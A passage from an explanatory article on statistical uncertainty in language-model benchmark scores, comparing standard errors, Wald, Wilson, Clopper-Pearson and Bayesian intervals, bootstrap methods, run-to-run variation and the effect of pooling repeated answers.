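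Unequal weights can have the same effect on bounded scores. If a single pass-or-fail task counts for half the benchmark score, the repeated scores form two separate groups, and adding items to the other half only narrows each group.

### Questions as draws from a population

The mathematics so far has taken for granted that there is a true mean and a distribution from which the items come. Miller's population of questions supplies both. He supposes that it is infinite and that the questions in an evaluation are independent draws from it, and he writes the score on question i as

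sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

where xᵢ is the system's average score on that question over many attempts, and εᵢ is the chance part of this particular answer, which averages to zero. Because xᵢ depends on which question came up and εᵢ on how the system happened to answer it, the variance of a score has two parts:

variance of s = variance of x + average variance of ε

The first part is question-sampling variance and the second is answer-sampling variance. The SD from a single run includes both but doesn't show how much each contributes.

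For scores of any kind, the estimated standard error is

SE = √( [Σ(sᵢ − mean)² / (n − 1)] / n )

and for scores of 0 or 1 Miller gives the shortcut

SE = √( mean × (1 − mean) / n )

For 150 right answers out of 200, both come to 3.1 points. Some evaluation software instead estimates the SE by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new sets from the observed item scores and measuring how much their means vary. Miller considers this unnecessary for a plain average of many independent items, where the formula gives the SE directly.

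He recommends printing the SE in parentheses beneath the score, along with the number of questions. In an example with invented results, a model scores 65.5% on the 5,000 questions of the mathematics benchmark MATH, with (0.7%) below it. Multiplying the SE by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 1.4 points on either side of the score. Anthropic explains that conclusions drawn using the SE should generally still hold if someone wrote a new benchmark with the same distribution of difficulty.

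### Fractional scores and the Llama 3 report

Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), adopts much the same view. It treats benchmarks as finite samples from an underlying distribution and prints 95% intervals with a half-width of

1.96 × √( S × (1 − S) / N )

for a score S on N items. It concedes that scores cannot really be Gaussian, because they have limits, but says that preliminary bootstrap experiments supported the approximation for discrete metrics. It then prints intervals for some metrics that are not discrete, which is the error Miller found.

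In the long-context results, each item on Qasper, a question-answering test, gets an F1 score, which can be any fraction from 0 to 1. The largest Llama model scores 49.8 ± 18.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 18.5 ± 14.4. Both half-widths are what the binary formula gives for 28 items. That formula uses only the mean and the number of items, so the half-widths would be the same whether the F1 scores were all close together or all 0 or 1.

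The binary formula can only overestimate the variance of item scores between 0 and 1. For a mean score m, it gives m(1 − m), the largest variance such scores can have. The actual variance is lower by the mean of s(1 − s) over the item scores s. The quantity s(1 − s) is never negative, and it is largest, at 0.25, for an item with half credit.

How much this matters depends on the metric. SQuALITY, a summarisation test, scores each item with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order in the model's summary. The largest Llama model scores 15.4 ± 7.9, which fits about 80 items. Item scores on such a metric may well lie close together, since few summaries match the reference wording perfectly or not at all. If their SD were 5 points, the correct half-width would be 1.1 points instead of 7.9.

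An interval that is too wide can hide a real difference between two models. But Miller expects the Llama intervals for reading comprehension to be too narrow, because several questions share each passage.

### Whether there is a population

People who build benchmarks rarely draw items at random from a defined population. They write questions, collect them from exams or use whatever data exist. This raises the question of what repetition the SE refers to.

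*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) discusses language models that screen abstracts for a systematic review, a survey of all the research on one question. It points out that once a model has classified every abstract for a review, the results cover the complete population, so there is no sample to generalise from. The paper recommends that anyone who still reports a confidence interval state which population it refers to. It also advises against binomial intervals, which rest on the binary formula's assumptions, because the abstracts found for one review are unlikely to be independent and identically distributed.

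Even if a benchmark's questions are a sample from a larger population, it may be the wrong population. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that benchmarks rarely give a good estimate of performance on related real-world tasks. If so, the SE may correctly describe the uncertainty in the model's mean score on questions like the benchmark's, but be of little use to someone deciding whether to deploy the model.

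The computer scientist Ben Recht (2025), in *metascience of pull requests*, makes a broader case against error bars that would apply even to a perfectly random sample. He rejects them as part of what he loosely calls classical inferential statistics, meaning frequentist claims about how a system will do on data outside the sample. He argues that machine learning developed largely without these methods and that their guidance has often been misleading. He also thinks that systematic errors matter more than sampling errors and that mandatory significance tests would stifle progress. The one norm he wants strengthened is openness of code, data and models, because anyone who doubts a result can try the code.

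He has a good point about systematic errors. The reply limit that cut off Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its score by more than ten times the SE, and someone with access to the code and the replies could have found the problem without any statistics. But rerunning open code on the same 200 items doesn't show whether a three-point lead would hold on 200 others, which is the question the SE addresses.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2025), in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*, agrees with Recht's criticism of the long checklist that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires of authors, but disagrees with the description of statistics as arbitrary rules. He thinks language models will keep succeeding without new statistical theory but would still benefit from it. He also criticises how statistics is often taught, as a choice between making very strong assumptions, such as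 simple random sampling, and claiming that nothing can be believed without them.

The population view is easier to defend if one avoids that choice. Miller only supposes that the population exists, so nobody has to believe in an actual list of all possible questions. Anyone who uses a score to predict how a system will do on other questions is already treating the benchmark's items as a guide to them. The SE measures the chance error that prediction would have if the items were as good a guide as a random sample. The Llama report describes its intervals as a lower bound on the real variation, because the choice of items is only one source of it.

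Even so, SD/√n is not always a lower bound. Suppose a benchmark always has 100 easy items and 100 hard ones, and a system gets 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones right. Its mean score is 75%, and SD/√n gives an SE of 3.1 points. Across new versions with the same quotas, the SE would be only 2.7 points, because the balance between easy and hard items is fixed.

An unrepresentative set of items is a more serious problem, because the bias it causes doesn't shrink as the benchmark grows. If the items are easier than the intended tasks and this adds 5 points to the score, the typical total error is √(SE² + 5²). Going from 200 items to 2,000 reduces the SE from 3.1 points to 1.0, but reduces the total error only from 5.9 to 5.1.

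Occasionally a benchmark's items really are sampled from a larger population. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) builds a smaller and cheaper benchmark by sampling from AMLworld, an existing dataset for detecting money laundering. The population is therefore a dataset that someone could, in principle, test in full. Because the sampling uses strata and unequal weights, SD/√n would be wrong, so the paper computes a sampling SE based on how the items were chosen. It reports the SD between runs separately, and which of the two is larger varies.

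### If the items are the whole target

Someone who rejects the population of items, or has no interest in it, can treat the items as fixed. The mean score is still random if the system's answers vary from run to run. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, considers performance on the fixed items the right target for reporting results on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems. For broader questions, such as whether a training method narrows the range of problems a model can solve, Ye thinks the population is usually the right target.

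With fixed items, differences in difficulty are no longer sampling noise, so the question-sampling variance drops out. If a system gets item i right with probability pᵢ, then for one run

SE on the same items = √( mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n )

Three imaginary systems, each with a true mean of 50% on 200 binary items, show how much this can change the answer. The middle row uses Miller's example, in which difficulty is spread evenly over the whole range, and the last row uses an extreme case from Ye.

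| Chance of a right answer | SE for new items | SE on the same items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on every item | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 3.5 points | 2.9 points |
| 100% on half the items, 0% on the rest | 3.5 points | 0 |

The last system gets the same score every time. Reporting that score with ± 3.5 is reasonable if the 200 items represent a larger set of items, but wrong if only those 200 matter. Real systems can differ greatly from the one in the first row. Ye cites work on repeated runs of coding tests in which the binomial interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set of problems.

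The Gaussian shape also needs checking again, because the central limit theorem depends on how many items have results that vary. If a system always gets 148 of the 200 items right, always gets 48 wrong and has an even chance on each of the other four, its average score is 75% and the SE on the same items is 0.5 points. With only four items varying, the score can take just five values, from 74% to 76%.

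Estimating this smaller SE requires repeated answers to the same items, because we can't tell from a single 0 or 1 whether the system would score the same again. With only one answer per item, SD/√n is a conservative substitute.

The smaller figure also supports a narrower claim. NIST points out, using results on GPQA Diamond, that two models may differ significantly in accuracy on the benchmark itself but not on the wider population of similar questions. A paper could then correctly report that one model beats the other on the benchmark's 198 questions, but this would not show that the same model would win on a new set of similar questions.

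## Intervals for small benchmarks and for scores near 0% or 100%

The usual 95% interval is the mean ± 1.96 × SE. If 95% of repeated scores lie within 1.96 SEs of the true accuracy, then the interval contains the true accuracy in 95% of repetitions. For right-or-wrong scores, statisticians call this the Wald interval.

An interval calculated as the mean plus or minus a multiple of the SE assumes that the distribution of the mean is close to Gaussian and that the SE calculated from the observed scores is close to the true one. Both approximations get worse when there are few items, or when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. The errors also compound. A score that is near 100% by luck has a small SE, so the interval is both too high and too narrow.

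### Two scores that break the formula

If a system gets 49 of 50 items right, its score is 98%, the SE is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 50), or 2.0 points, and the 95% interval runs from 94.1% to 101.9%. With 50 items, the upper limit passes 100% whenever the system gets 47, 48 or 49 right.

Cutting the interval off at 100% does not solve the problem, because the lower limit is also too high. A true accuracy of 94% lies just outside the interval, but a system with that accuracy gets at least 49 of 50 items right 19% of the time, so a score of 49 is weak evidence against 94%.

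The problem is worse with a perfect score. If a system gets 20 of 20 items right, all item scores are the same, so their SD and the SE are both zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Software that applies the formula correctly will show an accuracy of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.0. But a system with a true accuracy of 90% gets all 20 items right 12% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues found both failures in published results. The results came from a mathematics competition with 15 problems and a 20-question test by the software company LangChain, in which models spell out strings with 26 tools, one for each letter.

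These failures reduce coverage. A system with a true accuracy of 98% gets all 50 items right in 36% of repetitions, and the interval then shrinks to the single value 100% and misses the true accuracy. As a result, an interval that is supposed to cover the true accuracy 95% of the time covers it only 64% of the time.

### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta intervals

Edwin Wilson published a remedy in 1927. The Wald interval calculates the SE once, from the observed score. Wilson's method calculates it separately for each possible true accuracy θ, and keeps every θ for which the observed score p satisfies

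|p − θ| ≤ z × √(θ(1 − θ) / n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ, whose two solutions are the limits:

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For a score of 49 out of 50, the 95% Wilson interval is 89.5% to 99.6%. It includes 90% because a true accuracy of 90% would have an SE of 4.2 points, which puts the observed 98% only 1.9 SEs away. For a perfect score, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²), which is 83.9% for 20 out of 20. The method still assumes that the mean is Gaussian, but it doesn't calculate the SE from the observed score, which may be high by luck.

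Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, describes the centre of Wilson's interval as a weighted average of the observed score and 50%. This is about what the score would be if the benchmark had four more items, half of them answered correctly. Alan Agresti and Brent Coull based a shortcut on this, which adds two right answers and two wrong ones and then uses the ordinary Wald formula. Their interval is easy to calculate, but it can still extend past 100%. For a score of 49 out of 50, it runs from 88.3% to 100.6%.

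The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, does without the Gaussian altogether. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which a score as high as the observed one, or higher, would have a probability of exactly 2.5%. Its upper limit is the accuracy at which a score as low as the observed one, or lower, would have that probability. The probabilities come from the binomial distribution, which gives the exact chance of each number of right answers. For 20 of 20, the lower limit solves

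θ²⁰ = 0.025

so θ is 83.2%. The upper limit is 100%.

Clopper-Pearson intervals have at least 95% coverage whatever the true accuracy, but they are often wider than necessary because the number of right answers has to be a whole number. For the system with a true accuracy of 98% on 50 items, the Wilson interval covers the truth in 92% of repetitions and the Clopper-Pearson interval in 98%. The difference comes from scores of 47, which occur 6% of the time and for which only the Clopper-Pearson interval includes the true accuracy. Coverage jumps from 92% to 98% because the interval for a score of 47 either includes the true accuracy or doesn't.

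A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which accuracies are plausible before anyone sees the results. With a uniform prior, every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. After k right answers out of n, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is

Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

The Beta distribution is a family of curves between 0 and 1, and this one has a height proportional to θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The interval usually leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. If the prior is right, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval. A 95% confidence interval is instead built by a method whose intervals would contain the true accuracy in 95% of repeated measurements.

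An interval that leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end excludes the observed score when that score is 100%. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 83.9% to 99.9%. The 95% highest-density interval, which keeps the most plausible accuracies, runs from 86.7% to 100%. Another option is the Jeffreys interval, which uses the prior Beta(½, ½) and so puts more weight on accuracies near 0% and 100%.

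| Method | 49 of 50 right | 20 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ± 1.96 SE | 94.1% to 101.9% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 89.5% to 99.6% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 89.4% to 99.9% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 89.6% to 99.5% | 83.9% to 99.9% |
| Jeffreys | 91.0% to 99.8% | 88.3% to 100% |

The choice of prior matters with so few items. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the two Bayesian lower limits differ by more than four points. For 150 correct out of 200, by contrast, the Wilson interval is 68.6% to 80.5%, within about half a point of the Wald interval at both ends.

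All these methods require right-or-wrong scores and independent items. The items may differ in difficulty if they are drawn at random from a population, because each draw still has the same overall chance of a right answer.

Recent papers use Wilson intervals mainly to avoid a width of zero. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting failures in model-written text, points out that 180 failures in 180 prompts would give a Wald interval of 100% to 100% and a Wilson interval of 97.9% to 100%. In one condition Qwen3-7B never failed, and its Wilson interval is 0% to 2.1%. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of when models step in to protect someone, collected 30 answers per condition, so a behaviour that appeared in all 30 has a Wilson interval of 88.6% to 100%. The study used a single scenario, and it warns that the intervals describe variation within a condition and don't support conclusions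 about other scenarios.

Wilson intervals can also have coverage well below the nominal level when there are few attempts. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends them for agents that attempt a task only a few times, and describes the coverage as close to nominal with as few as three attempts, which overstates the coverage for some success rates. An agent with a true success rate of 94% succeeds on all three attempts in 83% of cases. In nearly all the others it succeeds twice, and the 95% Wilson interval for two out of three ends at 93.9%. The coverage is therefore 83%, although the interval usually misses the true rate by very little.

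### What the bootstrap does with few items

Each resample in a bootstrap consists of n items drawn with replacement from the n observed items, so some items appear several times and others not at all. In the simplest version, the percentile bootstrap, the 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resamples' means.

Resampling the items can't produce limits above 100%, but like the Wald interval, it treats the observed items as the whole population, so it can't account for kinds of failure that the benchmark happened to miss. If all 20 answers are right, every resample contains 20 right answers and the interval again has zero width. With 49 of 50 right, 36% of resamples contain no wrong answers and only 2% contain more than three. The interval is therefore 94% to 100%, almost the same as a Wald interval cut off at 100%.

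### Bowyer and colleagues' simulations

Measuring coverage requires knowing the true accuracy, so Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one they generated 200 sets of answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). This gave 80,000 simulated benchmarks, and they repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

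At 100 items, the nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. A Gaussian interval with that coverage would extend 1.78 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. The bootstrap intervals also had too little coverage, even with 10,000 resamples per benchmark. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to the intended coverage at all four benchmark sizes, and the Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

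Much of the Wald interval's shortfall in coverage comes from scores of 0% and 100%. When true accuracies are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, every number of right answers from 0 to n is equally likely on a benchmark of n items. The share of benchmarks with all answers right or all wrong is then 2/(n + 1), which is 50% for 3 items, 18% for 10 and 2% for 100. The Wald intervals for these scores have zero width and miss the true accuracy. At 100 items, these misses account for most of the 2.5 points by which coverage falls below 95%. Coverage would be higher than 92.5% for a system that is unlikely to score near 0% or 100%.

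The design also favours the Beta interval because the true accuracies were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees correct average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues tested the effect of this match by drawing accuracies clustered around 50%, 83% or 17% while keeping the uniform prior. The Beta intervals became too wide on small benchmarks, but the excess width shrank quickly as items were added. Fixed accuracies of 50%, 80% and 95% gave much the same results.

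### A score that is not a mean of items

Some benchmark results can't use the SE formula at all. Suppose a model has to find the spam in 100 messages. It correctly flags 18 spam messages, misses 4, wrongly flags 2 harmless messages and correctly leaves 76 alone. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are spam, 18/20, and recall is the share of spam that the model flagged, 18/22. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

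F1 = 2 × 18 / (2 × 18 + 2 + 4) = 0.857

The effect of one message on this result depends on the model's answers to the others, so the messages don't have individual scores whose SD could be divided by √n. The result is calculated without the 76 harmless messages that the model left alone, so it depends on only 24 of the 100 messages. The ordinary standard error formula does work for the Qasper results in the Llama 3 report, which average a separate F1 score for each answer.

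The delta method extends the central limit theorem to scores like this one by treating the F1 formula as approximately a straight line near the observed result. Using the number of spam messages that the model caught, the number that it missed and the number of false alarms, this gives

SE = √( F1 × (1 − F1) × (2 − F1) / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed) )

In the example, the SE is 0.058 and the 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 0.97. If the model makes no mistakes, F1 is 1 and the SE is zero again.

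Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method. It adds one to each of the four counts, draws thousands of sets of proportions from the resulting distribution, calculates F1 for each set and takes the middle 95% of the F1 values. In their simulations, these intervals had close to the intended coverage, while the bootstrap intervals were too narrow. Anglin adjusts the bootstrap in a similar way, adding one or two invented observations to each count before resampling. This improved coverage in Anglin's simulations, where the Wald interval and the ordinary percentile bootstrap were the least accurate methods.

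### Partial credit and ratings

Wilson intervals don't apply to partial credit or to ratings. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested a wider range of methods to choose the defaults for evalstats, a Python package for analysing evaluations. The simulations cover right-or-wrong scores, continuous scores between 0 and 1, and Likert scores (ratings from 1 to 5). For right-or-wrong scores, Arawjo used 12 true accuracies from 2% to 98%. The continuous and Likert distributions include skewed, two-peaked and zero-inflated shapes. Arawjo simulated 2,000 benchmarks for each combination of distribution and benchmark size.

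Arawjo also took small random samples from the results of real models on large benchmarks, treating the mean on the full benchmark as the true value. This part of the study had no Likert scores, because large benchmarks rarely use them.

The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for benchmarks of up to 100 items. The worst case is the lowest coverage for any single combination of distribution and size.

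| Scores | Method | Synthetic data, average | Synthetic data, worst case | Real data, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | t | 83.7% | 16.6% | 91.5% |
| Right or wrong | Percentile bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 91.0% |
| Right or wrong | Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.8% |
| Right or wrong | Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 95.6% |
| Right or wrong | Beta posterior, uniform prior | 94.9% | 81.0% | 95.9% |
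| Right or wrong | Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Continuous | t | 91.4% | 37.6% | 94.8% |
| Continuous | Percentile bootstrap | 90.7% | 37.4% | 93.8% |
| Continuous | Logit-t | 95.1% | 90.4% | 96.1% |
| Likert | t | 94.7% | 92.7% | not tested |
| Likert | Percentile bootstrap | 93.5% | 83.4% | not tested |
| Likert | Logit-t | 95.6% | 93.8% | not tested |

The zero-SE problem explains the worst-case coverage of 16.6%. A system with a true accuracy of 98% gets 10 of 10 items right in 82% of repetitions. The interval then has zero width and misses 98%, so coverage can't be much above 18%. The larger multiplier of Student's t doesn't help, because the SE it multiplies is zero.

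The synthetic data for right-or-wrong scores are harder on the intervals than most evaluations would be, because seven of the 12 true accuracies are at most 10% or at least 90%. On real data, the t interval's coverage was 91.5%, which is still too low but much better than its 83.7% average on the synthetic data.

For right-or-wrong scores, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval. The Jeffreys interval did about as well, but Arawjo chose the Wilson interval so that the package would consistently use frequentist methods, which don't need a prior. The uniform-prior interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend had good average coverage, but its coverage fell to 81.0% in the worst case because its prior pulls extreme scores towards 50%.

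For continuous and Likert scores, the recommended interval is the logit-t interval. In its usual form, it converts the mean m to log odds, log(m/(1 − m)), calculates a t interval on that scale and converts the limits back, so they can't fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For 20 items with a mean of 0.90 and an SD of 0.15, the ordinary t interval is 0.83 to 0.97, while the logit-t interval is 0.80 to 0.95, which extends farther towards the middle of the scale. When the SD is zero and the logit-t interval would have zero width, evalstats uses a Clopper-Pearson interval instead.

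In the results for Likert ratings from 1 to 5, the ordinary t interval's coverage never fell below 92.7%, even when ratings piled up at one end of the scale. A researcher who reports a mean rating with a t interval therefore has little to gain from switching to another method.

### The dispute about the bootstrap

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items, because they were almost always too narrow. The percentile bootstrap's coverage at different numbers of items shows which sizes the warning applies to.

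| Items | Right or wrong, synthetic | Right or wrong, real | Continuous, synthetic | Continuous, real | Likert, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.4% | 85.5% | 86.2% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| 30 | 79.7% | 90.9% | 90.5% | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| 50 | 87.8% | 93.6% | 92.3% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| 80 | 90.4% | 94.9% | 93.5% | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| 100 | 91.4% | 95.3% | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.6% |

The evidence clearly supports a warning at 15 items. The bootstrap reached its intended coverage on real data at 80 or 100 items, so a warning that covers all benchmarks of up to 100 items is cautious for a single mean.

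More elaborate versions of the bootstrap don't reliably fix its low coverage. The BCa bootstrap, which adjusts the percentiles for bias and skewness, averaged 82.4% coverage on synthetic right-or-wrong scores. Arawjo describes the smooth bootstrap as the one variant that holds its nominal coverage on continuous and Likert data. For single means, the results support this only for Likert scores, where its coverage averaged 95.9%. On synthetic continuous scores it averaged 92.8%, with a worst case of 37.7%.

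The job site Indeed defended the bootstrap in a 2026 post on its engineering blog, using simulations of a classifier with a true accuracy of 70%. With one run per item, the nominal 95% bootstrap intervals had 95.2% coverage at 100 items, 96.0% at 200 and 95.2% at 400. These results don't contradict Arawjo's, because an accuracy of 70% with at least 100 items is an easy case in which perfect scores practically never occur.

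Miller holds that plain averages don't need the bootstrap. Indeed's engineers reply that an unnecessary method can still be appropriate, and that more complicated scores and sampling schemes are common. They found no real difference between the bootstrap and a Gaussian interval for plain accuracy, but the bootstrap also works for other scores without a new formula for each. This is a good argument for using the bootstrap on large benchmarks. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes evaluation software that handles up to millions of examples and computes bootstrap intervals for every score. Even so, Mitra notes that the percentile bootstrap can be biased for small samples and offers Wilson intervals for proportions.

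The bootstrap is least useful for plain accuracy on a small benchmark, where Wilson's formula is simpler and more accurate. It is more useful when no formula exists, but the F1 simulations show that small samples are still a problem.

### How many items are enough

Miller recommends the central limit theorem for evaluations with finite variance and "a large number of questions", without saying how many that is. Bowyer and colleagues accept the theorem for benchmarks with thousands of items, but in their title they advise against using it below "a few hundred". The two papers therefore agree about MATH, which has 5,000 problems. The smallest benchmark in Miller's invented example is the programming test HumanEval, with 164 problems. For 137 right answers, the Wald interval is 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval is 77.1% to 88.4%. The endpoints differ by less than a point, so the dispute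 hardly matters even for HumanEval.

It matters more for scores near 100%.

| Score | Items | Mean ± 1.96 SE | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 56.0% to 94.0% | 53.1% to 88.8% |
| 75% | 100 | 66.5% to 83.5% | 65.7% to 82.5% |
| 75% | 1,000 | 72.3% to 77.7% | 72.2% to 77.6% |
| 98% | 50 | 94.1% to 101.9% | 89.5% to 99.6% |
| 98% | 100 | 95.3% to 100.7% | 93.0% to 99.4% |
| 98% | 1,000 | 97.1% to 98.9% | 96.9% to 98.7% |

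With 100 items, the two methods' limits differ by about a point at a score of 75%, but their lower limits differ by more than two points at 98%. Any cut-off for the number of items would therefore have to depend on the score.

Even a minimum number of items for one particular accuracy would be unreliable, because coverage doesn't rise steadily with the number of items. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the exact coverage of the Wald interval. For a true accuracy of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 items but only 91.9% with 40. With 100 items, it is 95.2% for a true accuracy of 10.6% and 91.1% for 10.7%.

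Their most striking example involves a rare event, such as a failure that occurs on 0.5% of items. Coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 items, then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because the interval for a benchmark with exactly one failure has an upper limit just above 0.5% at 591 items and just below it at 592. About 15% of repetitions have exactly one failure, and from 592 items onwards all of their intervals miss the true rate. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at 953 items and falls to 85.2% at 954.

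Textbooks often allow the Wald interval if the expected numbers of right and wrong answers are both at least 5, or at least 10. The example with 40 items and 50% accuracy passes both tests, with 20 of each. Brown and colleagues also proved that such rules don't guarantee 95% coverage, however large the benchmark is. A minimum of 5 allows coverage as low as 87.5%, and a minimum of 10 allows 92.6%. The shortfall at 92.6% hardly matters for a rough comparison on a leaderboard, but it matters more for a claim that a dangerous failure is rare.

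For right-or-wrong scores, there is little need for a cut-off between small and large benchmarks, because Wilson's formula requires only the score and the number of items, and it gives nearly the same answer as the Wald interval when the benchmark is large. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 items. Above 40, they find these two and the Agresti-Coull interval very similar, and recommend Agresti-Coull because it is the simplest. They also report that the coverage of the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals drops sharply very close to 0% and 100%, so the Clopper-Pearson interval is the better choice for someone who needs guaranteed coverage there.

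Dependence between answers can affect an interval far more than the choice of formula. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested models on strategic games, with repeated trials that shared a prompt and a game history. It computed Wilson intervals as if the trials were independent, then computed bootstrap intervals by resampling whole groups of related trials. For individual models, the bootstrap intervals were typically about four times as wide.

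## Standard deviation across repeated runs

Researchers also get related answers when they run a whole benchmark several times. Five runs of a 200-question benchmark produce 1,000 answers, five to each question.

Suppose a system scores 71%, 74%, 75%, 76% and 79% in five runs of a 200-item benchmark that marks each answer right or wrong. The mean is 75%, and a paper could print any of three numbers after the "±".

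| Figure | Calculation | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run SD | SD of the five run scores | 2.9 points | How far one run typically lies from the system's average on these items |
| Run-to-run SD / √K, for K runs | 2.9 / √5 | 1.3 points | How precisely the five runs together estimate the average on these items |
| SE across items | 43.3 / √200 | 3.1 points | How precisely one run estimates the average on new items of the same kind |

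The run-to-run SD is already the standard error of a single run's score on these 200 items, so there is no reason to divide it by √200. It measures how much that score varies when the run is repeated. All five runs used the same items, so the SD doesn't include the variation that would come from using a different 200.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation for coding agents. The study combined three models with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The run-to-run SD was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, and the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. For example, the model DeepSWE-preview, run in the nano-agent program, averaged 31.4% with a run-to-run SD of 1.0 point. Its SE across items is 2.1 points, so reporting only "±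 1.0" would make the score seem twice as precise as it is for coding tasks in general.

### Two systems that both score 75%

Miller's split of the variance of item scores into a question-sampling part and an answer-sampling part is an application of the law of total variance. The two parts simply add up because the chance part of an answer averages to zero on every item. For right-or-wrong scores, with a chance pᵢ of success on item i and an overall mean p, the sum is

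p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The left side depends only on the mean, so two systems with the same score have the same total, however differently it divides.

An inconsistent system might succeed with probability 0.9 on half of the 200 items and 0.6 on the other half. Its mean is 75%. Every pᵢ lies 0.15 from the mean, so the question-sampling variance is 0.15² = 0.0225. The answer-sampling variance is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.165. A consistent system that always gets the same 150 items right and the other 50 wrong also scores 75%, but its answer-sampling variance is zero and its question-sampling variance is 0.1875.

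Repeating the benchmark K times and averaging divides only the answer-sampling part by K:

SE on the same items = √( answer-sampling variance / (K × n) )

SE for new items = √( (question-sampling variance + answer-sampling variance / K) / n )

| | Inconsistent system | Consistent system |
|---|---|---|
| Question-sampling variance | 0.0225 | 0.1875 |
| Answer-sampling variance | 0.1650 | 0 |
| Run-to-run SD | 2.9 points | 0 |
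| SE for new items, one run | 3.1 points | 3.1 points |
| SE for new items, average of five runs | 1.7 points | 3.1 points |
| SE for new items, unlimited runs | 1.1 points | 3.1 points |

Running each system five times nearly halves the inconsistent system's SE for new items but doesn't change the consistent system's. A paper could report five runs of the consistent system as "75 ± 0", which is correct for these 200 items. On another 200 items drawn from the same population, the score would typically differ by about 3 points.

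To get the SE for new items, Miller recommends averaging the K scores on each item and dividing the SD of those averages by √n as usual. This does not require separating the two variances.

### Pooling the answers from all runs

Miller warns against pooling repeated answers as if they were independent items, because several answers to one question are not independent draws from the population of questions. Pooling the 1,000 answers here and applying the binary formula would give both systems an SE of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000), or 1.4 points, which is wrong for either purpose. After five runs, the inconsistent system's SE is 1.3 points on the same items and 1.7 points for new ones, and the consistent system's is 0 and 3.1 points.

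Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, nevertheless include the pooled formula among their recommended methods. They gave GPT-4o with web search 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents, and repeated each question 64 times. The model averaged 63.5%. The pooled formula would give a 95% interval of ±1.7 points, because it treats the 3,200 answers as if each came from a different question. Their results table instead gives ±11.8 points, which matches the interval calculated from one average per question, so they evidently didn't use the pooled formula there.

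In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent LeetCode programming problems and graded the programs with the site's own judge. For GPT-4.1, which passed 59.6% of the time, the pooled 95% interval, which treats all 495 runs as independent, was 8.6 points wide. An interval for new problems of the same kind was 18.2 points wide, and one for the same 99 problems was 4.1 points wide. For the typical model, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set. In simulations modelled on three of the systems, nominal 95% pooled intervals contained the mean for the wider population of problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

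How far pooling goes wrong depends on the intraclass correlation (ICC), the correlation between the scores of two answers to the same item:

ICC = question-sampling variance / (question-sampling variance + answer-sampling variance)

The inconsistent system has an ICC of 0.12 and the consistent one an ICC of 1. For a claim about new items, the pooled SE is too small by a factor of

√(1 + (K − 1) × ICC)

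With five runs, this factor is 1.2 for the inconsistent system and √5, or 2.2, for the consistent one. Zhou and colleagues found a median ICC of 0.74, which gives a factor of 2.0 and accounts for the error they measured.

### What the intraclass correlation says about consistency

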